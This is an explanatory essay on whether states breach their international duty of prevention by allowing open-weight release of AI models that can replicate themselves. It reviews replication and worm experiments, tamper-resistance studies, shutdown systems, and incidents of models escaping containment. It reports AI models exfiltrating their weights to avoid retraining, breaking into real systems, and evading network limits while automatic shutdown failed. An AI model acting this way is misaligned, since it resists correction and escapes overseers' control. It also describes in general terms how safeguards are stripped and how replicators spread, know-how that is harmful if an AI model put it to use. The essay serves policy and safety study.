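# Does a state breach its duty of prevention by permitting open-weight release of AI models that can replicate themselves?

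## What does it mean for a state to permit the release of a model that can copy itself?

Under international law, a state must take reasonable care to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. This is called the duty of prevention. The standard of care is due diligence, so a state must make a serious effort but does not have to guarantee success. How the duty applies to artificial intelligence is unsettled. One hard case is a model that can set up working copies of itself on other computers and that its developer has posted online for anyone to download. No court has decided whether a state that permits such a release breaches the duty, and the arguments on either side are mostly based on older disputes that did not involve computers.

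### Weights, hosted models and open-weight release

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but running it takes far less. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights of one model from the Chinese company Alibaba take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly the size of a large video game. In the study, the model ran on two graphics processors, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour.

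Developers give people access to a model in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay with the developer or its cloud provider, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor use, close accounts, correct faults or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Many people call such models "open-source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term because developers often withhold the training data and much of the code. The missing parts make little difference to the risk, since anyone who has the weights can use and change the model.

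A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a developer can release the weights of a hosted model at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. They wrote for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, also finds that nobody can recall weights after release. Because the risks cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest.

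People usually modify a published model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. A company might fine-tune a model to handle legal documents or to write better Swahili. The same procedure can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, at what Özcan and colleagues call minimal cost and effort. But the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger with those models to come mainly from well-resourced people.

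### Ability and tendency

A model on its own only produces text. To do anything on a computer, it needs a harness, a program that runs the model's text as commands and returns the results. Developers call the combination an agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in.

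To copy itself, an agent must get into a second machine with suitable processors, find its own weights and copy them across, install the software that runs models, start it, and check that the new copy responds. A model that can do all of this as an agent is replication-capable. A replicator is a system that is already running and keeps making copies of itself outside anyone's control.

Published weights make the copying much easier. A hosted model has no access to its own weights, so it cannot copy itself unless it breaks into its developer's servers. When Air and colleagues tested hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, they had to give the agents the weights of an open-weight model to copy. In some runs, the agent worked out that these weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website where developers post models, instead of transferring the supplied copy.

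Air and colleagues separate capability, whether a model succeeds if it tries to replicate, from propensity, whether it tries at all. Their tests, in which several open-weight models succeeded some of the time, measured only capability, because a prompt told each model to break into a machine and copy itself there. The evidence on propensity is more mixed. Researchers have provoked attempts in staged situations, for instance by telling a model that its developer was about to replace it, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in late 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

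A model's low propensity to copy itself is somewhat reassuring if the model is hosted, but much less so if its weights are published, because a person can tell it to replicate in a paragraph of instructions. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse. They may be right about models that escape human control unprompted. But deliberately launching a self-replicating model is misuse, and misuse by people who download and modify the weights is central to their list.

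### Two routes to state responsibility

The general rules on when a state is responsible for a wrong come from articles adopted by the International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law. The articles are not a treaty, but according to *Attribution of acts or omissions to the state*, a guide by the law firm VKP, tribunals in investment disputes widely rely on them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. Under Article 2, a state is responsible when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not define those obligations, so the duty of prevention needs a separate legal basis.

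The conduct of government organs, including ministries, regulators and the legislature, counts as conduct of the state, but the conduct of private people generally does not. A state can therefore be responsible for harm caused by a private person only if its link to that person is strong enough to make the conduct its own, or if its organs failed to take proper care over that person.

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent private conduct, or for the conduct itself if the state adopts it, and the Tehran embassy case shows both. In 1979 militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice did not treat the seizure as an act of Iran, but it held Iran responsible for doing too little to protect the embassy or to end the occupation. Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities then endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The Court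 held that from that point the occupation was an act of the Iranian state.

The tests for attributing private conduct to a state are strict. The state must have instructed, directed or controlled the conduct, or later adopted it as its own, and the Court reads "control" to mean effective control over the particular operation. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, argues that a state's own negligence is often easier to establish. It requires no proof that the state intended the harm, or even that it knew of the risk, provided that it should have known. The disadvantage for the injured state is that a negligent state is responsible for its own lack of care and not for the act that did the damage. This affects both the reparation it owes and the countermeasures that other states may take against it.

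Claims about open-weight release will nearly always have to rest on negligence. Most developers are private companies that publish for their own reasons, and the person who later turns a model into a replicator may have no connection with any government. A court can then examine only what the releasing state, the one with jurisdiction over the developer, did or failed to do about the publication.

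A release by a state-owned developer is not automatically an act of the state. Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* quotes a United Nations definition of a state-owned enterprise as a separate commercial entity in which the government has a controlling interest, and international law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders. The release becomes an act of the state if the developer is exercising governmental powers, which posting a commercial model online hardly involves, or if the state uses its ownership to bring about that particular release.

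A private developer's release would also be attributable to the state if the state ordered it. Funding the developer would probably not be enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to attribute all the acts of the Nicaraguan contras to the United States, despite heavy American subsidies, because it had no proof that the United States had effective control over the operations in question.

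If a state orders publication, the publication is the state's own act, so it can hardly argue that it had no power to stop it. The claimant must still show that publishing breached an obligation. If a third party later launches a self-replicating model using the weights, that launch remains the third party's act, however the weights became public.

### Four kinds of permission

To "permit" a release can mean at least four things, and each puts different conduct of the state under examination.

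A state may permit release simply by having no law on the subject. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that the United States had only voluntary guidance on AI risk and no enforceable framework specifically for open-weight models. A state may also have a law that covers these models but focuses on other issues. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open-weight and hosted models alike, but by the same account they concentrate on matters such as content control and intellectual property. In such cases, the conduct to judge is the omission of the legislature and government. The state cannot defend itself by saying that its own law allowed the release, because international law alone determines whether conduct is internationally wrongful. But the omission alone does not prove a breach, and the claimant has to show that a reasonably careful state would have acted by then.

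A state's failure to use a law it already has looks harder to defend, as when a regulator has the power to demand tests before publication and never demands them. The power suggests that somebody in government foresaw the problem, and it shows that the state had a means of acting. On Besson's account, the care a state owes varies with factors that include its knowledge of the risk and its capacity to act.

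A state's position is more ambiguous when it approves a release after review. The approval is plainly an act of the state, and because the file records what its officials knew, the state can't plead ignorance of what they found. But a serious review is also about the best evidence of care it could offer, so a state that examined a model thoroughly and misjudged it may well be in a better legal position than one that didn't examine it at all.

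Some governments promote open release through funding or political backing. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI in a declaration. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, the web version of a report by Özcan and colleagues, the French developer Mistral presents its open-weight models as serving France's aim of sovereignty in AI. General encouragement does not make a company's release an act of the state. Nor does express approval of a particular release, unless the state also adopts the release as its own. But promotion is still state conduct, and a claimant has a stronger case against a government that presses for publication without asking for tests than against one that stayed uninvolved.

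### The case of States A, B and C

In a hypothetical case, a private developer in State A tests a new model before release. In 30% of the trials the model, on instruction, sets up a working copy of itself on a second machine with no human help. The trials are simplified because the developer tells the model which machine to attack, leaves an easily exploited weakness in that machine, installs no defences and provides the necessary processors. State A's regulator could have required a review before publication but did not. The developer publishes the weights. Seven months later an unknown person in State B downloads the model, modifies it and launches a replicator, which spreads to State C and disables hospitals there.

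Only the regulator was acting for State A. The developer published the model on its own account, and the person in State B had no connection to State A or the developer. State C therefore cannot treat the attack on its hospitals as State A's act, and has to base its claim on the regulator's failure to use an existing law. It also matters legally that the hospitals failed. Besson notes that a state breaches most obligations of prevention only once the harm has occurred, though other scholars dispute this for environmental harm.

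The 30% figure does not fully support either side. A reviewer would have learned from it that the model could carry out the whole sequence, which State A should at least have wanted to know, but not how the model would perform outside the laboratory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a substantial gap between performing the component tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. Air and colleagues, whose own targets were similarly easy, think the main obstacle in the wild is probably finding vulnerable machines with the right processors.

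State B may also be responsible, since the launch took place on its territory, but that would not relieve State A of responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's articles, each state is responsible for its own conduct, even when another state is responsible for the same injury.

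## Can openly released models already replicate without human help?

In laboratory experiments since 2024, several openly released models have set up working copies of themselves on other machines without human help, and in 2026 some broke into those machines first. But the researchers made the task easier than it would be on the open internet, and nobody has confirmed a case of a model replicating outside a test.

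### The first studies

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai, led by Xudong Pan, published the first widely discussed result in December 2024. It put an open-weight model from Meta and another from Alibaba into a harness and instructed them to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, the models copied their weights and harness and changed their approach when they hit errors. But the copies only had to reach a separate filesystem, and the result fell short of the threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

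In March 2025 the team reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested had replicated themselves. Some of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters, which are essentially a model's weights. The leading hosted models have far more. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba succeeded 70% of the time, but as Air and colleagues point out, it had direct access to the target machine and did not need to break in. Sceptics objected that ordinary software copies files all the time, and that anyone who found a copied model could simply shut it down.

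In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the components of replication separately. Its 86 tasks cover four abilities: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting weights out of a developer's servers, installing them on new machines, and staying there for long periods. The researchers did not ask any model to do the whole sequence. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models managed many of the components and were improving quickly. The strongest, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten attempts at each task. Air and colleagues cite a later report from the Institute in which success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

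*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, still rates the evidence on replication as speculative and conflicting. It counts the Fudan work as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. That is a fair reading of both studies, but the review considers no others on this point, and the experiments of 2026 went much further.

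### Breaking in, then copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the first of these experiments and published it in May 2026. They told an agent on one machine to break into a second machine and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The best-performing open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, or 33%. With so few runs, its true success rate on this task could plausibly be from about 22% to 47%. The model has 27 billion parameters and needs a single graphics processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

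The 33% leaves out runs in which the model refused the task, which makes a large difference for some models:

| Model | Weights it copied | Successes | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 | 81% | 72% |
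| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 | 6% | 6% |

For an open-weight model, the rate without refusals is the better measure of the danger, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

Claude Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen's weights, not its own, so its 81% success rate is not a rate of self-replication. Air and colleagues use it to estimate how well open-weight models will do the same job once they catch up with stronger models. The rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

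Most failures came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but it finished the copy in only 19%. Runs tended to fail when the first agent handed the copying over to a second. Air and colleagues attribute most of these later failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of working memory, rather than to a lack of ability in the model. If they are right, a better harness would raise the success rates without changing the weights. They had not tuned the harness for any particular open-weight model.

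The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In a contained environment, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step of the chain and 6% at the third. They then rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still running when the researchers stopped the experiment. This shows that a chain is possible over the internet, but one successful run is not enough to estimate a success rate. The researchers had also set up each machine so that it pointed to the next.

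### A week on a closed network

Three hops along a prepared route is far from spreading freely. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment that came closer. A worm is malicious software that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, and this one used an open-weight model to work out how to attack each new machine it met. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and left it alone for seven days.

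On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, wrote that it exploited nearly three-quarters of the network, which follows the study's figure of 73.8%. But 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70%. The 73.8% seems to be a share of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm identified on average.

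Some of the copies were incomplete. The worm installed the model on machines with a graphics processor. On weaker machines it installed only the surrounding software, which sent its queries back to a machine that had the model. A count of complete replicas alone would therefore be lower than 20.4, though the difference would hardly matter to the owner of an infected machine.

The harness matters more. Guan and colleagues built theirs for this purpose, and it gave the model technical information that small models tend to lack. They argue that earlier evaluators dismissed small models too soon, because such models can reason well enough to attack a network if they are given the facts. Given published security advisories, the worm even exploited three weaknesses that had become public only after the model's training ended. The researchers have kept the harness private, so someone who downloads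 the same weights has a model that could drive such a worm but still has to build the rest.

In June 2026, another Fudan team tested how well models break into harder targets (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*). The results are only indirect evidence about replication, because no model had to copy itself. The team set up 300 servers, each with one vulnerable service and either one or three secure ones, and gave the agent only the server's network address. Across 19 open-weight and proprietary models, success rates ran from 10.7% to 69.3%, and more capable models generally did better. When the strongest models failed, it was usually because of poor tools or poor use of them, not weak reasoning. This makes it harder to dismiss the Palisade result as a product of easy targets, though every server still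 had a known vulnerability.

### Cheap devices

The Palisade and Toronto experiments both depended on machines with powerful graphics processors, which are still a small fraction of the machines on the internet. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study of whether a replicator could do without such processors by using household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives some of the details. Anthropic's team bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or a thousand tokens in about 43 minutes.

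In a separate test of spreading, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman conclude that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate end to end in simplified conditions. The devices required no authentication, which was a big simplification, and Anthropic's researchers treat the result as an upper bound. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

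GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Z.AI. CAISI, the United States government's AI testing centre, has measured how well the model develops exploits and how well it resists hijacking by outsiders.

Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer did worse. They could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. One 9-billion-parameter model did get a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware in the study. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with small replicators possible soon afterwards. These would be slow, doubling in number over days, but hard to stop because they would have no central point to switch off.

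Models of this size failed in Anthropic's tests, although Qwen3.6-27B had already succeeded a third of the time in Palisade's, most likely because the tasks were different. Palisade's model moved between servers with suitable processors and split the work between two agents, while Anthropic's models had to work with unfamiliar consumer hardware. The smallest models still fail at much simpler tasks. When Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control, it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

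### What the tests leave out

The researchers had planted a way into every target in these experiments or left one open. Air and colleagues gave each target a single, easily exploited flaw and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally have. They also stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. Guan and colleagues planted weaknesses that are common in real corporate networks, which is more realistic, but real networks also contain machines with no known weakness. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests also removed some security steps.

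The researchers also told the models what to do, as anyone deliberately launching a replicator would. Evidence on whether models try to replicate without being told to comes from other, more contrived studies. Air and colleagues cite one in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, it copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

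The biggest omission in these experiments is that nobody tried to find and remove the copies. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, and Air and colleagues told their agents which machine to attack, so neither study shows how well a replicator would survive if it had to find its own targets and evade a security team.

The number of copies of a self-replicating model grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. By a rough calculation, a copy that succeeds in a third of its attempts, as Qwen3.6-27B did, needs more than three attempts at suitable machines in its lifetime. At the 6% success rate that Palisade measured on the third step of its chain, it needs at least 17. The experiments provide an estimate of the success rate against easy targets, but not of how many attempts a copy would get in the wild, which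 depends on how many vulnerable machines it can reach and how quickly defenders act.

Air and colleagues think defenders would struggle to keep up, because a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. But the 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, and intruders often try to avoid notice. A replicator that moves 119 gigabytes of weights and then keeps a graphics processor busy is much more conspicuous. Air and colleagues accept that these signs make detection possible in principle, but reply that such large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. That reply seems good for AI companies and cloud providers, but weaker for a hospital.

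### The experts' doubts

Some experts are cautious about this work. Pan has said that the Fudan experiments do not prove that uncontrolled spread is imminent, only that the risk is worth assessing before more autonomous agents are widely used. Jessica Ji, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, observes that researchers often set up the environment or word the prompt in a way that encourages the behaviour they are looking for. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI security researcher who now runs a security company, considers it a little early for self-replication but thinks current models are capable of it.

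Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, raises another doubt, calling the threat less novel than it seems. Worms do go back to 1988, when one written by Robert Morris of Cornell University got out of his control. In 2017 the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service without AI. Guan and colleagues accept these precedents but argue that a worm driven by a language model is harder to stop. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so defenders can stop it by fixing the flaws it exploits, while one driven by a language model can try something else. Their experiment supports this, since one worm got into very different kinds of machine by different routes. It is less clear how much this adaptability would help against well-maintained systems. WannaCry spread through a flaw for which a fix had been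 available for months, so even a worm with a fixed set of attacks found plenty of neglected machines.

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* described Anthropic's publicity about an earlier model, Claude Mythos, as "AI fearmongering-as-hype". Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that open-weight models are dangerous, because it sells access to hosted models and competes with companies that give theirs away. That is a reason to check its results against other people's. Palisade and university teams in Shanghai and Toronto had already shown replication by models that anyone can download, which supports Anthropic's basic finding. Its forecast for small models on household devices has no independent support yet.

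Nicolas Papernot, one of the researchers behind the Toronto worm, thinks malicious people could build software that makes open-weight models replicate, even modest ones. He still opposes restricting these models because researchers need them to build defences.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

The closest thing to a real case is a set of accidents in 2026, when models under test attacked systems outside the test. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, the environment was online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In a similar incident at OpenAI, a model reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

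Neither incident is known to have involved a model copying itself. They weaken one objection to the laboratory work, that models succeed only against targets designed to be broken into, because these models broke into real organisations' systems. But no such break-in by an openly released model has been recorded. The models in both cases belonged to companies that keep their weights private, and the companies were running them without the safeguards they add for the public.

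### Levels of replication capability

Whether a model can replicate without human help is a matter of degree, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The leading developers' rules are not much help. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved replication into a research category that no longer delays a release.

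The experiments suggest five levels of self-replication, based on how much of the process a system has completed without human help and how much resistance it met.

| Level | What the system has done | Open-weight models with evidence at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate steps | Completed individual parts of the sequence but not the whole | Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer on household devices |
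| 2. Copying | Installed a working copy on a machine it could already use | The successful models in the Fudan studies; GLM-5.2 on simulated devices |
| 3. Breaking in and copying | Broken into a weakly protected machine and installed a working copy | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| 4. Spreading | Spread for days through a varied network that nobody was defending | The model used by Guan and colleagues, in their purpose-built harness |
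| 5. Surviving | Found its own targets on the open internet and outpaced attempts to remove it | None |

A model counts as replication-capable from level 2 upwards. For harm to other countries, level 3 seems the more sensible threshold for concern, because a system that can copy itself only onto machines it already has access to will not spread far. Open-weight models had reached level 3 by May 2026.

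GLM-5.2 is hard to place in the table because it spread through eight devices in a row, more than most level 3 models have, but did not have to get past a login. It might well reach level 3 if someone ran Palisade's test on it. The table records what researchers have demonstrated, and most models have never been given most of these tests.

The levels describe a model together with its harness, the software built around it, so the same weights can reach a higher level after release. Guan and colleagues reached level 4 with a model small enough to run on one graphics processor, mainly by improving the harness. Once a model is released, anyone can do the same or fine-tune it, and nobody can recall the weights. A developer's test at release therefore shows only the minimum level the model can reach.

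In the case of States A, B and C, the model copied itself in 30% of trials against an easy target, which puts it at level 3, the same level as Qwen3.6-27B. The replicator that later crossed a border and disabled hospitals was at or near level 5. Somebody had to raise the model from level 3 to around level 5 in the seven months after its release, and no experiment has yet shown how hard that would be.

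## What control is lost once weights are public?

In the case of States A, B and C, someone had seven months to turn a published model into a dangerous replicator. If the developer had kept the weights and offered the model only over the internet, it could have refused that person an account, noticed what they were trying to do, or switched the model off. By publishing the weights, the developer gave up those options, and State A's government lost most of the measures it could have ordered the developer to take.

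### Five controls compared

| Control | Hosted model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse users | The developer can vet customers and turn some away | Anyone can download the weights or get a copy from someone who has them |
| Monitor use | The developer can examine requests and look for patterns across accounts | The developer sees nothing of what people do on their own machines |
| Correct faults | One change reaches every user | The developer can post a corrected version, but the old one still works |
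| Withdraw access | The developer can close one account or all of them | The developer can remove its own download page, but not other people's copies |
| Shut down | The developer can stop the model on its own servers | Whoever runs each copy has to stop it |

A government usually exercises these controls through the developer. If the model is hosted, it can send an order to one company, but once the weights are published it would have to find everyone who holds a copy, and many of them will be in other countries.

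A developer that can refuse users can offer its riskier services only to some people. OpenAI, for example, gives only vetted specialists access to its most capable tools for cyber defence and the life sciences, according to the 日本時事新聞 news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company also searches its records for people who misuse its public models and can connect evidence from several accounts. In the case of States A, B and C, such a search might have found the person in State B while they were still experimenting.

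Nobody can run such a search on a published model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that developers will find it hard to monitor misuse of open-weight models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code instead encourages developers to add safeguards before release and to warn downstream users of the risks.

Publishing weights also makes faults harder to correct. If a hosted model turns out to help attackers, the developer can fix it for every user at once. Once the weights are public, the developer can only offer a corrected version, and people who want to exploit the fault will keep the old one.

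### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version.

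According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

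The Department had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers, which now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests than before. The Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

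The order may not have been justified. Anthropic argued that one narrow weakness was not a reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and its later tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill then before Congress would have given it power over some kinds of remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued to have the order set aside.

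These doubts about the government's authority and judgement did not affect its practical ability to stop the model. If the order was a mistake, the government could reverse it after less than three weeks of lost access. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have been useless even if the danger had been real, because the company would no longer have controlled the copies. The new classifier would also have been little help, because the people holding the weights would not have had to use it.

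### OpenAI's halt system

The other case concerns models that OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy document from 18 November 2026, reports that the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Control Room, the system that does this, tracks the research jobs that run OpenAI's models.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under development. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores permissions between checks. OpenAI's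 *Control Room* adds that model output also stops if Control Room goes down, so a model could not free itself by disabling the system. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system, which the company says it can already take offline.

The 35 seconds start when a person or program gives the order. Noticing the problem and getting the order through can each take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models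 until 1 October while it investigated and added further barriers.

So a developer that keeps its weights private can still fail to stop a model promptly. Its control also covers only its own machines. If the model had copied its weights to a server elsewhere during those two and a half hours, the engineer would not have stopped the copy by ending the job.

OpenAI could not build Control Room into an open-weight release, because the permission check is part of the software on its servers, not the weights. People who download the weights choose their own software, which can run the model without anyone's permission.

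### Licences, takedowns and built-in safeguards

Developers have tried to keep some control through licences that forbid dangerous uses. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue a user who breaks it, if the developer can identify them, but the weights still work for people who ignore the terms. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence expressly prohibited it. The threat of a lawsuit is even less likely to deter someone planning to attack hospitals.

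A takedown has a more direct effect, since it stops new downloads from the site that carries it out. It doesn't remove the copies people have already made, and anyone with a copy can put the model back online. Copies of a popular model spread quickly, so a takedown might work within an hour of an accidental upload but would do almost nothing to contain the model after seven months.

Many of a hosted model's protections, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's account monitoring, are separate from the weights, so people who download the weights do not get them. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the model but cannot make people run it. The safeguards in the weights themselves are mostly behaviors learned in training, such as refusing certain requests, and further training can remove them.

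People routinely remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face (*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). Hundreds derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. Users may also weaken a model's safeguards without noticing when they fine-tune it for an innocent purpose.

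Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive modification, so far with limited success. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences meant to resist tampering, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each model's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, and counted only attacks that left the model's general ability largely intact. Every model, including the five with extra defences, scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best against it.

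These models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, whereas the smallest model that broke into a machine and copied itself in Palisade's experiment had 27 billion. The cost of fine-tuning protects the largest models a little, but less so as computing gets cheaper.

The developers of these defences have tended to overestimate them. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that a safeguard withstands thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best defences last several hundred when other researchers attack them. A state that relied on a developer's figures could therefore greatly overestimate how long a safeguard would hold.

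A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered material on hazardous biology out of the training data, then tried to teach the resulting models the subject by fine-tuning. The models appeared to resist more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tested, although differences between the studies make the comparison rough.

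Filtering would probably not do as much against replication. Hazardous biology is a fairly separate body of knowledge, and most users will never miss it. A model that copies itself mainly needs to move large files, install software and fix errors, which are the same skills people want in a coding assistant. A developer could filter out material on breaking into computers, but someone could put that material back through the harness, much as Guan and colleagues did for their worm.

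### What remains possible after release

Governments and companies still have some control after weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are narrow points in the supply of something users need.

Hosting sites cannot recall a model, but they can remove versions with the safeguards stripped out, and they could refuse to carry software that makes a model replicate. These measures would hardly affect a skilled attacker, but they would make more difference to people who depend on others to do the difficult work. In the Toronto experiment, the harness did much of that work. The thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face suggest that sites have not used this power much.

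Cloud providers have more leverage, because many people who want to run a large model have to rent the processors. A provider can check its customers, look for suspicious activity and cut off a machine that is running a replicator. This works best against someone who rents machines in their own name. A replicator that breaks into machines may be running on an innocent company's account, so the provider has to tell it apart from that company's legitimate work. If it spreads to office servers or television boxes, no cloud provider is involved.

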